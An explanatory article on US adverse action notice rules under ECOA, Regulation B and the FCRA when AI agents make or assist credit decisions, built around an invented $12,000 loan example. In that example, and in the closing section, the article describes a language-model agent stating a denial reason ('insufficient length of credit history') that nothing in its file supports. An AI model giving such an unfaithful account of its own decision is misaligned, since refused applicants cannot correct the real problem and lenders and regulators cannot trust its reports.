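# Adverse action notices when an AI agent makes the credit decision

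## How a credit agent reaches a decision and what a refused applicant is owed

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give that person an adverse action notice, with either the specific reasons for the refusal or an explanation that the applicant can ask for them. "Adverse action" legally means refusing credit on substantially the terms the applicant requested, and it also covers certain unfavorable changes to an existing account. The duty falls on the creditor, meaning the person or company that regularly takes part in deciding whether to extend credit. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, when lenders relied on loan officers and printed tables of points to decide applications. Lenders have since begun using AI agents for parts of that work, but the creditor still owes the reasons.

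### From application to decision

A credit agent is an AI system built around a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that takes several steps to make or recommend a credit decision. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes an agentic system as one that starts with a goal, splits it into smaller tasks, chooses and calls tools, and revises its approach based on the results. FinRegLab, a research organization in Washington, says firms can set up such systems to make and execute decisions without ongoing human involvement.

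A loan applicant fills in a form and may upload pay slips or a letter, from which the agent extracts the amount, term, employer, stated income and similar fields. The agent then retrieves records about the applicant, most importantly the credit report, which a consumer reporting agency compiles from the person's borrowing history. It also consults the lender's policy documents, but often sees only the few passages that a search returns, not the whole manual. If the search misses the paragraph on exceptions, every later step proceeds without it.

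The agent then calls tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator, a database query or a service that totals the deposits in the applicant's bank account. It chooses its next call partly based on the result of the last one, so two applicants to the same lender may go through different checks. One of the tools is usually a scoring model, a statistical model that turns an applicant's data into a number predicting repayment. The lender sets a cutoff for that number in advance.

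The language model then receives everything the agent has gathered (the form, the records, the policy passages, the tool results, the score and any letter) and writes a conclusion. This step follows no formula, and it is the only one where a letter about a family illness or a lost job can affect the decision, since a letter has no agreed value in points. Finally, the agent either passes a recommendation to an employee or records the decision itself and triggers the notice, depending on the lender's setup.

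With a traditional scorecard, the lender awards points for each characteristic, say more for ten years of credit history than for two, adds them up and compares the total with a cutoff. The same application gives the same total every time, and a clerk could redo the sum on paper. If an applicant falls short, the lender can look up where they lost points. A credit agent uses the score as one input among several, so it can refuse an applicant whose score passes the cutoff. No number shows how much weight the language model gave a letter. If the model writes down a reason, that reason is also generated text and may not match what produced the decision. Researchers have tested how often the two agree.

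### How far lenders use agents

Lenders have used AI for decades. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, recalled in a speech that another governor had noted its use in consumer loan underwriting (judging whether a loan is a good risk) as early as 1997. Agents built on language models are recent, and it is hard to say how many credit decisions they are involved in.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organizations, 352 of them financial firms. Of the firms, 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, and 23% had moved past the pilot stage. Separately, 54% were using or, more often, piloting some kind of AI in credit risk and underwriting. Neither figure measures the share of lenders whose agents decide on credit. The first covers agents doing any job, and four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office functions. The second covers every kind of AI,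 including the kinds of statistical models lenders have used for decades. The sample also leans toward young financial technology companies, which adopt agents more readily than banks do (57% against 45%). At most 52% of these firms use agents in credit decisions, and the share is probably much lower.

Most of the credit agents that lenders have described publicly assist employees. TD, the Canadian-American bank, launched its first in May 2026. It gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, as Crosman (2026) reported in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. Its steps are close to those above. According to iPhone in Canada's *TD Bank Just Cut Mortgage Paperwork From 15 Hours to 3 Minutes* (2026), the agent pulls the important figures out of the documents, calculates income, checks the file against the bank's lending policies and writes a summary.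 A review that took an underwriter about 15 hours now takes the agent under three minutes, but an employee still makes the final decision.

Corporate lending looks similar. Marcus Chromik of Deutsche Bank, interviewed in McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, described agents that help draft analyses for credit officers. In *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending*, Forrester places the early projects in middle- and back-office work and expects agents to fall short of full autonomy over the following year. Banks that use AI tools to score business borrowers and draft loan memos have often not updated their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

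An agent that only assists an underwriter can still determine the outcome, because the underwriter starts from the income figure the agent calculated and the facts it included in its summary. If the agent takes the wrong figure from a pay slip and the underwriter refuses the loan because of it, a person has made the decision, but the agent's error is part of the real reason.

The claims for agents that go further come mainly from the companies selling them. Vesta, which makes mortgage-processing software, claims on its product page, *AI-native mortgage LOS*, that lenders already use its agents to take a loan from application through to funding, with staff handling whatever the agents cannot resolve. In a Vesta press release, an executive at the backer of one customer, Verus Mortgage Capital, says the agents read the firm's guidelines and complete real underwriting tasks. PYMNTS reported in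 *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) that real estate professionals can prompt an agent from Tavant, another software company, for an instant pre-approval letter for a particular buyer and amount.

All of these examples end in an approval or a referral to staff, and none of the lenders or vendors describes an agent that refuses applicants on its own. That makes commercial sense, because a lender can save most of the labor by letting software approve the clear cases and sending the rest to people. It is unclear how long lenders will keep to that arrangement. In an Australian survey that Broker Daily reported in *AI adoption is surging, but are lenders’ data systems ready?*, 51% of respondents would let AI decide without human review only where the risk was low, and 2% were comfortable with fully autonomous decisions at scale across most uses. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer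 Finance AI Standard* gives a similar picture of banking, lending and insurance: "No one has exactly gone all in yet."

A lender can also use a language model at the end of the process, to write the adverse action notice. FinRegLab's *From Innovation to Impact* (2026) reports that Affirm, which lends to shoppers at checkout, uses generative AI to write these notices in more natural language and can match the tone to the customer's. A lender could do this while leaving the credit decision to an ordinary scoring model.

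### Why Congress required reasons

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status, and in 1976 added this duty and extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules and covers businesses as well as consumers who apply for credit. If a credit report or similar record plays a part in the decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS noted in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

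*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, opens with a passage from the Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments on why creditors should give reasons. The first purpose was to deter discrimination, which the committee thought creditors would avoid "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". The second was to teach refused applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient", for example that they had changed jobs recently or already owed too much. Before, they might have heard only that they had not met the lender's standards. A statement of reasons would also give applicants a chance to correct any wrong or incomplete information the creditor had used.

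Adverse action notices work only if the reasons they give are true. Having to state a reason does little to deter a lender from discriminating if it can pick any respectable reason afterward. An applicant who is given the wrong reason works on the wrong problem, and any error in the file goes uncorrected.

Bankers seem to regard the notice as a real but imperfect protection. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals, 35% named debt collection as the function where AI carries the highest risk of harming customers or exposing the bank to regulators, and 25% named credit risk and underwriting. Wolters Kluwer explains that a refused borrower at least has a framework of disclosure to rely on, while a person in collections has much less. The order reversed for agentic AI without enough human control, which 33% considered riskiest in lending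 and underwriting and 30% in collections. That three-point gap is small for a survey of this size, and the answers are opinions about risk, not counts of actual harm.

European law addresses automated credit decisions through data protection rules, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which can include a refusal of credit.

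### The example application

In this invented example, an applicant asks for $12,000 over 36 months at 18% a year. That is 1.5% a month, so the monthly payment is 12,000 × 0.015 ÷ (1 − 1.015⁻³⁶), or $434. According to the credit report, the applicant already pays $1,520 a month on other debts. With the new loan, the total would be $1,954.

On the form, the applicant states an income of $4,600 a month. The agent calls a bank-data tool, which finds deposits of only $3,900 a month. The choice between the two figures changes the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments:

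| | Stated income | Bank deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,600 | $3,900 |
| Debt payments, including the new loan | $1,954 | $1,954 |
| Debt to income | 42.5% | 50.1% |

Under the lender's policy, an application above 45% needs compensating factors, which are strengths elsewhere in the file that offset the debt. This application reaches 45% at an income of about $4,342. The applicant's stated income is slightly above that figure, but the income shown by their deposits is well below it. Even on the lower income, the policy would allow a smaller loan of roughly $6,500 on the same terms without compensating factors.

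The scoring model estimates an 8.1% chance of default. The lender's limit is 10%, so the applicant passes.

The language model now receives the whole file, including a letter in which the applicant explains a three-month gap in employment and bank data that show two overdrafts. The model denies the loan and writes "insufficient length of credit history" in the reason field.

The length of the applicant's credit history had not come up in any earlier step. It may have been an input to the scoring model, but the applicant's score was a pass. The debt-to-income ratio seems a more likely cause of the refusal, if the agent relied on the deposits. So do the employment gap and the overdrafts, and the refusal may have taken two or three of these together. The stated reason is the one the language model wrote. The actual reasons are the factors that caused the refusal, whether or not anyone stated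 them, and nothing in the file so far identifies them.

An applicant who hears that their credit history is too short can do little but wait, while one who hears that the lender could not confirm their income might settle the matter in an afternoon with a few pay slips. The $700 gap may not be a discrepancy, because wages usually reach a bank account after tax, while lenders normally calculate debt to income from pay before tax. If so, the agent compared take-home pay with gross pay, which is the sort of mistake the Senate committee hoped applicants would be able to correct.

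What should the notice say when the lender has a record of the steps that led to a refusal, but none of those steps supports the reason given?

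## When a US notice is due and what it must contain

The lender must send the applicant in the example a notice whatever the reason for the refusal, because the refusal itself triggers the duty. Regulation B covers every method of evaluating credit, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, so the duty still applies when an agent makes the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, amended it effective July 21, 2026, but left the notice rules unchanged. The three changes described in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programs.

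### Which of an agent's actions trigger a notice

A flat denial is the clearest trigger for a notice. The CFPB's published definition of adverse action excludes refusals where the law forbids the loan or the lender does not offer that type of credit. Someone who asks a credit card company for a mortgage therefore gets no notice. Someone who asks for a five-year loan from a lender whose longest term is three years does get one, because the lender offers that type of loan and has rejected only the terms.

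An agent can also make a counteroffer of credit in a different amount or on other terms. In the example, the agent could have offered the roughly $6,500 that the lender's policy allowed. If the applicant accepts or uses the smaller loan, there is no adverse action. If the applicant turns it down or never replies, the refusal of the $12,000 counts as adverse action and the lender owes a notice. Regulation B lets lenders send the counteroffer and the adverse action notice together, which many would find simpler because it makes a second notice unnecessary. A lender whose agent answers most weak applications with a smaller or more expensive loan will owe fewer notices, and the borrowers who accept may never learn why they could not have what they asked for.

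A request for more documents is not adverse action, but the lender still has duties while it waits for them. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that is missing information the applicant could supply must either decide the application or send a written notice of incompleteness. The notice must name the missing information, set a reasonable period for supplying it, and warn that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application. An agent's chat message that only asks for two pay slips is not enough, because it includes neither the deadline nor the warning. The lender may ask informally first, but it must still send the written notice if the applicant doesn't supply the information.

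If the applicant ignores a proper notice of incompleteness, the lender can close the file without sending anything more. If the lender never sent that notice, closing the file amounts to a denial, and the lender may give "incomplete application" as the reason only if it lacked enough data to decide. The agent in the example had enough data to refuse, so the lender could not cite the missing pay slips afterward. Marking silent applicants as withdrawn does not remove the notice duty either, because the applicant must withdraw expressly.

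Agents can also monitor existing accounts and cut a customer's credit limit. A cut is adverse action unless it applies to all or substantially all accounts of the same class, so a cut to one customer's limit is usually adverse action. The lender owes no notice if the customer expressly agreed to the cut, or if the lender made it because that account was inactive, delinquent or in default at the time. The lender generally does owe notice if it cut the limit because of an old late payment that the customer has since paid. Declining a single purchase because it exceeds the limit or looks like fraud is not adverse action, but refusing a customer's application for a higher limit is.

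### When a chat becomes an application

Most of these rules apply only when someone has applied for credit. An application is an oral or written request for credit that follows the creditor's procedures. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, those procedures include what the creditor actually does as well as its stated policy. A lender that requires its own form but also makes credit decisions on oral requests therefore accepts oral applications. By the same logic, a lender whose AI agent makes credit decisions in a chat window would be accepting applications there.

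Someone who only asks about loans has made an inquiry, which needs no notice. The inquiry becomes an application if the lender evaluates information about the person, decides to decline, and tells them so. The CFPB's test depends on how the lender responds, not on what the person asks. In one of its examples, a caller gives his income and the price of some land and asks whether he qualifies for a loan. The call is still an inquiry because the employee describes the general lending policies, explains that a decision would require a look at all his qualifications, and offers to send a form.

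Suppose the applicant in the example had first told the lender's chat agent that they earned $3,900 a month and had monthly debts of $1,520, and asked about borrowing $12,000. If the agent explains the 45% limit and links to the form, it has handled an inquiry. If it instead calculates a ratio of 50.1% and replies that the lender could not approve the loan, it has denied an application, and the lender owes a written notice. A reply that the person could qualify for $6,500, with an explanation of how to apply, is harder to classify. The CFPB lets lenders tell people what they could qualify for without turning the inquiry into an application, but this reply also implies a refusal of the $12,000.

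A loan officer can learn to avoid the second kind of answer, but a language model trained to be helpful is likely to give it because it answers the question most directly. The lender may not know that it has denied anyone, since there is no form, no application number and nothing to start a deadline. It also may not know where to send the notice. In a comment on telephone applications, the CFPB requires the lender to ask for the caller's name and address and releases it from further duty if the caller declines to give them. The comment covers only the telephone, so a lender with an anonymous chat window would have to argue that it applies by analogy.

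A preapproval request counts as an application if the lender's program involves a comprehensive analysis of the person's creditworthiness, followed by a written commitment to lend up to a set amount. If the program doesn't offer such commitments, the lender can treat requests as prequalification and must send a notice only if it tells the person it is refusing them. How the instant letters from Tavant's agent are treated would depend on whether they bind the lender.

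### Deadlines

| What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The lender receives a completed application | 30 days to notify the applicant of an approval, counteroffer or denial |
| The lender receives an application with something missing | 30 days to notify the applicant of a decision or of what is missing |
| The lender denies an incomplete application | 30 days from the denial |
| The applicant does not accept a counteroffer | 90 days from the date the lender notified the applicant of it |
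| The lender cuts or closes an existing account | 30 days from the action |
| The notice offers reasons on request | 60 days for the applicant to ask, then 30 days for the lender to answer |

The first deadline is the hardest to apply to an agent because it depends on when the application is complete. An application is complete once the lender has received all the information it regularly obtains and considers for that amount and type of credit, including credit reports. That point is clear when a lender uses a fixed checklist, but an agent that chooses its checks as it goes can always find something else to look up.

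The words "regularly obtains" suggest that an application can be complete without the extra lookups. Suppose a lender normally considers only the form, the credit report and the bank data, and has all three by March 2. The applicant should hear by April 1, even if the agent decides on March 20 to wait for another month of deposits. This is an inference, because the CFPB's comments do not address lenders whose checks vary between applicants, but the alternative would let an agent postpone the deadline indefinitely. Lenders must also collect information with reasonable diligence, for example by ordering the credit report promptly. Regulation B lets a lender settle the matter by listing in advance what a complete application contains.

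The lender meets the deadline by mailing or delivering the notice. If an agent records a denial on day 29 but the letter sits in a queue until day 32, the lender has missed the deadline.

### What the notice contains

For consumer credit, the notice must be in writing. It must state the action taken and give the creditor's name and address, a short standard passage on the federal ban on credit discrimination, and the name and address of the federal agency that oversees the creditor. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the notice need not use the words "adverse action" as long as it describes the action taken. If two people apply together, the creditor need only notify one of them, the primary applicant if it is clear who that is. A creditor that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can give all of this orally.

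A lender that offers the reasons on request instead of in the notice must give the name, address and telephone number of a person or office to contact. An applicant who asks on the last day allowed may not get an answer until 90 days after the notice, and by then the lender may have replaced the language model that made the decision. The lender must still give the reasons for the original decision, so it has to record them when the agent decides.

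Lenders have looser notice requirements for business applicants than for consumers. If a business is new or had gross revenue of $1 million or less in its last fiscal year, the lender follows nearly the same rules as for consumers, except that it can state its decision orally and can disclose the right to reasons on the application form. For larger businesses, and for trade credit (a supplier letting a buyer pay later), the lender only has to give its decision, orally or in writing, within a reasonable time, and 30 days always counts as reasonable. It must give written reasons only if the business asks for them in writing within 60 days. The lender may rely on the revenue an applicant reports, and it may give every business the fuller consumer notice.

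### How long the lender keeps records

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep the file on a consumer application for 25 months after notifying the applicant. For business credit the period is 12 months, or 60 days if the business has more than $1 million in revenue and doesn't ask in writing for the reasons or for the records to be kept. A lender that knows it is under investigation, or has been served with a lawsuit, must keep the file until the matter ends. A separate rule on small business lending data, which the CFPB narrowed in 2026 according to KPMG (2026), requires the lenders it covers to keep evidence of compliance for at least three years. The CFPB expects that evidence to include the applications.

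The file includes the application, the notice, the statement of reasons, and any other written or recorded information the lender used to evaluate the application. For a credit agent, that clearly includes the credit report, the tool results and the applicant's letter. It probably also includes the policy passages the agent retrieved, since a different passage could have led to a different decision.

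The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows two record-keeping shortcuts that suit older systems better than agents. A lender that enters items from the application form into a computer and decides mechanically, using only those items, can keep just the items. An agent that reads and weighs a letter does not decide mechanically. A lender may also skip storing a document if it can regenerate all the pertinent information in a timely manner. A language model can produce different text from the same file on a second run, so the lender should store the model's output when it is written. The lender can later use that record to test the agent's reasons.

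### Which company owes the notice

The creditor must provide the notice, and setting the terms of the credit counts as taking part in the decision. A lender that sets the policy and funds the loan remains a creditor even if a vendor's agent carries out every step. It is less clear whether the vendor is also a creditor. A company that sells software for lenders to run under their own policies does not seem to take part in the decision, but one that applies its own criteria and returns a yes or no might. An investor can also be a creditor if it influences the decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan, so an investor whose agent checks loans against its guidelines before they close could have to provide a notice too.

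Brokers and car dealers that only take applications and pass them to lenders count as creditors only under the rules against discrimination and discouragement, so they owe no notice. An AI agent that shops for a loan on the applicant's behalf, without taking part in the decision, seems to be in the same position, but the lenders it contacts may still owe notices. Suppose such an agent sends the $12,000 application to four lenders, and three refuse while the fourth approves. If the applicant takes the fourth lender's loan, the other three need not notify anyone. If the applicant turns it down, all three owe a notice. Regulation B gives them no extra time to find out whether the applicant took the loan, so a cautious lender will send its own notice either way.

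The three lenders can also have the agent's operator send one notice for all of them. The notice must name each lender and either offer reasons on request or show which reasons belong to which lender. A lender is not liable for the operator's mistakes if it supplied accurate information on time and maintains reasonable procedures to prevent violations. A lender could not use that defense if it passed along a false reason, such as "insufficient length of credit history", which the agent in the example wrote, if that was untrue.

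### Disclosures when outside information played a part

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a second set of duties that depend on where the lender got its information. They apply whenever a lender bases adverse action "in whole or in part" on a consumer report, even if the report played only a small role. Under section 615 of the act, the lender must tell the applicant about the adverse action and give the name, address and telephone number of the consumer reporting agency that supplied the report. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and that the applicant has the right to request a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it.

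If the lender used a credit score in taking the action, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries was one of them. These factors explain the score rather than the refusal, and the CFPB's comments state that listing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons. Lenders usually combine both disclosures in one letter, and Regulation B includes sample forms for this.

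The applicant in the example is owed these disclosures because the $1,520 in monthly debts came from a credit report. Without those debts, the new payment of $434 would be the only one counted, and the ratio on the lower income would be 11.1% instead of 50.1%. The agent may have refused the loan over the income figure, but the income was only a problem because of the debts. If the overdrafts were the real cause, the lender would have to show that the debts played no part, and nothing in its file shows this. The stated reason, length of credit history, would also normally come from the report.

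It is less clear whether the lender must disclose the score, because the applicant passed. But the lender gave the score to the language model as part of the file and cannot show that the model didn't use it, so disclosing it is safer.

An applicant who accepts a counteroffer does not get this notice, because the FCRA uses the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's definition of adverse action for credit. If a consumer report leads a lender to offer terms materially worse than those a substantial proportion of its customers get, the lender must generally send a shorter notice about the terms. Congress left enforcement of section 615 to federal agencies and officials, so its text gives applicants no right to sue over a missing notice.

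### Credit files, bank data, rental records and web pages

An AI agent may retrieve information that no credit bureau held. Whether that information is a consumer report depends mostly on who supplied it and for what purpose. The U.S. Code definition covers information bearing on someone's creditworthiness, character or way of living that a consumer reporting agency communicates for use in deciding eligibility for credit. Such an agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply these reports to others.

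Information from any other outside source falls under a weaker rule. If it contributes to a denial of personal credit or a higher charge, the lender must tell the applicant that they can ask in writing, within 60 days, what the information was. If they ask, the lender must disclose the "nature of the information" within a reasonable time. The applicant does not get the name of the source, a free copy of the information or a formal way to dispute it. A similar rule covers certain information from the lender's own affiliates.

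The credit bureau file is undisputedly a consumer report. The status of an applicant's bank account data is less settled when it arrives through an aggregator, a company that connects to people's banks with their permission and passes their records on. FDATA (2026), a trade association in this industry, argued in a letter to California's financial regulator that a company that only transmits records at the customer's direction is a conduit and should not count as a consumer reporting agency, while one that assembles the records for use in credit decisions already falls under the FCRA. FDATA has an interest in keeping the first category large, and its letter does not settle how to separate the two.

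Some suppliers have settled this question for their own products. Plaid sells its bank-data reports through Plaid Check, a subsidiary it describes as a consumer reporting agency. Mastercard publishes the FCRA's official notice to users of consumer reports. A lender needs to know which product its agent's tool called, because one company can both pass on raw records and sell assembled reports. In the example, the tool returned a monthly total of $3,900. If the supplier added up the deposits, that looks like assembling or evaluating information. If the supplier passed on the raw transactions and the lender's agent added them up, the lender did the evaluating and the weaker rule probably applies. When applicants upload their own bank statements, they are the source, so neither rule applies.

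Rental records are treated similarly. A company that collects tenants' histories from many landlords and sells them for eligibility decisions is a consumer reporting agency, and the FCRA's definitions list tenant records among the specialties of such agencies. A landlord who answers the lender's question about one former tenant is reporting firsthand experience, which the definition of a consumer report excludes, so the weaker rule applies.

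The law is least settled for web pages. If an agent searches the web and finds a local news story about the applicant's employer, the weaker rule seems to fit because no agency supplied the story. It is less clear which rule applies when a vendor scrapes the web and sells the results as a profile. In a 2015 case that Mintz (2015) describes, a magistrate judge found that LinkedIn's reference searches were not consumer reports, partly because employers used them to find people who knew a candidate and not to judge the candidate. A lender could not easily make that argument if its agent reads a profile to check an applicant's job.

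A newer case may give a clearer answer. Job applicants sued Eightfold AI in January 2026, claiming that its candidate rankings, which draw on data scraped from social media and other online sources, are consumer reports (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The company asked the court in April to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers use internally and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The case is about hiring, but a vendor whose credit agent gathers outside data and evaluates applicants for many lenders could face the same claim and would probably make the same defense.

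The CFPB proposed a rule that would have made clear that many data brokers are consumer reporting agencies, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported it. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that much of the text no longer matched its reading of the FCRA, according to *CFPB withdrawal of the proposed rule on Harmful Data Broker Practices*, a summary by NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors. A lender unsure how to classify information its agent found can treat the supplier as a consumer reporting agency, name it in the notice, and also offer to disclose the nature of the information.

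### When the retrieved record is wrong

Small errors in a retrieved record can determine whether an application is approved. If $200 of the $1,520 in monthly debts belonged to another person with a similar name, the applicant's real debt-to-income ratio would be just under 45% even with the lower income figure, and the policy would not have required compensating factors.

If the error is in a consumer report, the applicant can get the free copy, find the account that is not theirs, and dispute it with the agency named in the notice. The FCRA's dispute provisions require the agency to investigate for free, generally within 30 days, and to correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. The correction does not reopen the loan application, so the applicant has to ask the lender to reconsider or apply again.

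A credit score can also be wrong when the report is correct. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that it had sent lenders inaccurate credit scores because of a three-week coding error in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. A refused applicant who checked only their report might have found no error. The notice includes the score, so the applicant can at least question it.

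How an applicant corrects bank data depends on whether the company that supplied it counts as a consumer reporting agency, which is disputed. In *How cash flow data is evolving consumer reporting agencies*, Plaid promises that consumers can see its agency's reports, dispute them and have errors corrected. If a company has only passed records along, FDATA wants disputes to stay with the bank that holds the account. If the lender used a web page about someone else with the same name, the applicant can write to the lender, learn the nature of the information and tell the lender it has the wrong person, but no agency has to investigate.

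None of this helps if the record is accurate and the agent misread it. If the $3,900 is take-home pay, a dispute would only confirm the figure. The mistake would be comparing it with a limit meant for pay before tax, which only the lender can correct. To ask for that correction, the applicant would have to know that income was the problem, and the stated reason does not mention income.

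## What Regulation B accepts as the reasons for a denial

The applicant in the example will find out about the income figure only if the lender has to mention it, which depends on what Regulation B counts as a reason. The rule is two sentences in section 1002.9(b)(2). The CFPB's official interpretation adds nine comments, which distinguish between denials based on a score, a judgment or a fixed rule. The Federal Reserve published the first version of those comments in 1985, decades before lenders had AI agents.

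### Specific, principal and accurate

The CFPB's Regulation B requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reason or reasons for the adverse action. A lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or policies, or that they failed to reach a qualifying score. An AI credit agent could easily make this mistake, because it reads the lender's policy. For example, "Does not meet our unsecured lending policy" is not an acceptable reason, but "excessive obligations in relation to income" is. Telling applicants that the lender's AI rated their application too risky would presumably be insufficient too, since they learn as little from that as from being told they missed a qualifying score.

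The word "principal" is harder to interpret. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines it well. The paper also describes the notices as giving no more than four reasons. That is a common belief but not quite the rule, because the CFPB sets no number and comments only that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The comment is advice, but the duty to disclose the principal reasons is binding, so a lender with five principal reasons would seem to have to disclose all five.

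Under the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

In the example, if the debt-to-income ratio caused the refusal, the lender could write "excessive obligations in relation to income" without disclosing that it used $3,900 a month, where the figure came from, or what its limit was. The notice would be specific and true, but the applicant might not spot any mix-up between take-home and gross pay. If the agent instead refused because the form and the deposits did not match, the reason would be "unable to verify income", and the applicant would know to send pay slips.

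### How vague a reason can be

Courts have disagreed about how much of the reason for a denial an applicant should have to work out. In 1980 Terry Fischl asked General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) for a $12,000 loan toward a BMW. After GMAC reviewed his credit report, its credit supervisor decided that his history was too short and too thin, with no sustained monthly payments as large as the car loan would require. GMAC's letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". In *Terry S. Fischl, Plaintiff-appellant, v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation, Defendant-appellee*, Judge Politz (1983) wrote for a federal appeals court that this was misleading or, at best, excessively vague.

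A GMAC employee admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things. Fischl could not tell from it what to improve or correct, and his credit report did contain errors. It listed one of his two current jobs as a past job and a Sears account in good standing as only an inquiry. GMAC's staff gave him better reasons when he telephoned, but the court held that a later conversation did not make the letter adequate.

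In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), Judge Limbaugh declined to follow that decision. J.C. Penney had refused Sara Higgins a store card because her points total was too low, and it listed "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references" among the main factors. The notice did not explain that she had lost points for having a savings account but no checking account, and for having no major bank card or gas card. The judge accepted both reasons because the Federal Reserve's interpretation let lenders omit how or why a factor counted against an applicant. He called it a close question and wrote that without the regulations he would probably have found a violation. A court in Georgia had earlier rejected the nearly identical phrase "type of bank references" in a case against Amoco.

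A lender that wants to be safe everywhere should give reasons that meet the stricter standard in Fischl's case. An agent's language model can write "no installment loan with payments above $300 a month" as easily as "insufficient references", but it can also write an equally detailed reason that is false.

### Where the reasons must come from

The comments also tie the reasons to the part of the process that produced the denial.

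| How the lender reached the denial | What the reasons must be |
|---|---|
| On a score | Factors the system actually scored, including every principal one |
| On a judgment | Factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed |
| On a judgment, after the applicant passed the score | Factors reviewed in the judgment, even if the score also used them |
| On a judgment, after the score fell in a gray band | Factors from both the score and the judgment |
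| On an automatic rule | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

A gray band is a range of scores in which the lender reviews an application further instead of approving or denying it on the score alone. The same rules apply if the lender makes its judgment before running the score. For scores, the lender must disclose the actual reasons even if they would puzzle the applicant. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile", which may predict repayment for reasons that are not obvious.

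### Whether a language model's assessment is a judgment

To use the table, a lender has to know which row its agent belongs in. The form, the credit report and the scoring model are easy to place, but the language model's assessment is not.

Under the CFPB's definitions, a credit scoring system evaluates applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes". For the system to qualify as statistically sound, its makers must have built it by comparing creditworthy with non-creditworthy applicants, developed it to evaluate creditworthiness, and validated it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must also keep revalidating it. Any system that does not qualify is a judgmental system. The definition of a judgmental system does not mention a human being. General-purpose language models fail the tests for a credit scoring system because their developers trained them on ordinary text and compared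 no groups of borrowers.

Lenders have faced this question before with automated mortgage underwriting software. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* (2004), answering a banker's question about Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems, explains that Regulation B defines only two types of system, so an automated system that fails the statistical test is judgmental. By that logic, a credit agent is also judgmental.

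The best argument against relying on this definition is that it exists only to settle which systems may use an applicant's age as a predictor, and the CFPB's comment on it describes its purpose the same way. It may never have been meant to determine which reasons a lender must give. The wording also leaves a gap, because a system that is mechanical but not statistically sound would meet the definitions of both a credit scoring system and a judgmental system. If a lender has a language model turn twelve fixed fields into a number from 0 to 100 and refuses everyone below 60, it is scoring applicants, though without the statistical basis, and should probably draw its reasons from the twelve fields.

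The agent in the example, by contrast, chooses its own checks, reads a letter, and applies no cutoff to what it concludes, so "judgmental" fits it better than "mechanical", even though a computer does the work. A lender might bring a language model under the scoring definition by training it on the lender's own repayment records and validating the result, but it would presumably have to validate the model again whenever the supplier changed it.

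If a system is classed as judgmental, the CFPB lets the lender consider age only when evaluating some other element of creditworthiness, not as a basis for the decision in itself. A lender therefore has good reason to keep dates of birth out of the model's input.

### The person making the decision

If the judgmental rule applies, the comment requires the reasons to relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". "Person" cannot mean only a human being here, because no human reviews anything when an agent refuses a loan by itself. Under that reading, no reason could satisfy the comment, and the lender would be either unable to refuse anyone lawfully or free to write what it liked.

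Regulation B's definition of "person" includes a corporation, so the lender can be read as the person making the decision, and the factors its agent reviewed on its behalf as the factors the lender reviewed. The general comment on accuracy fits this reading, since it concerns the factors considered or scored "by a creditor". This is an inference, and none of the comments discusses software that makes credit decisions.

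The question is harder when an employee confirms the agent's recommendation. Suppose the agent shows an underwriter one line recommending denial for insufficient length of credit history, and the underwriter clicks to accept. If the underwriter makes the decision, length of credit history is the only factor the decision-maker reviewed, so it becomes the lawful reason even if it is false. A lender could make any false reason lawful this way. The corporate reading avoids this problem because the agent's review counts as part of the lender's. If the underwriter instead opens the file and forms a separate view, the reasons are the underwriter's own, though they may still rest on something the agent supplied, such as the $3,900.

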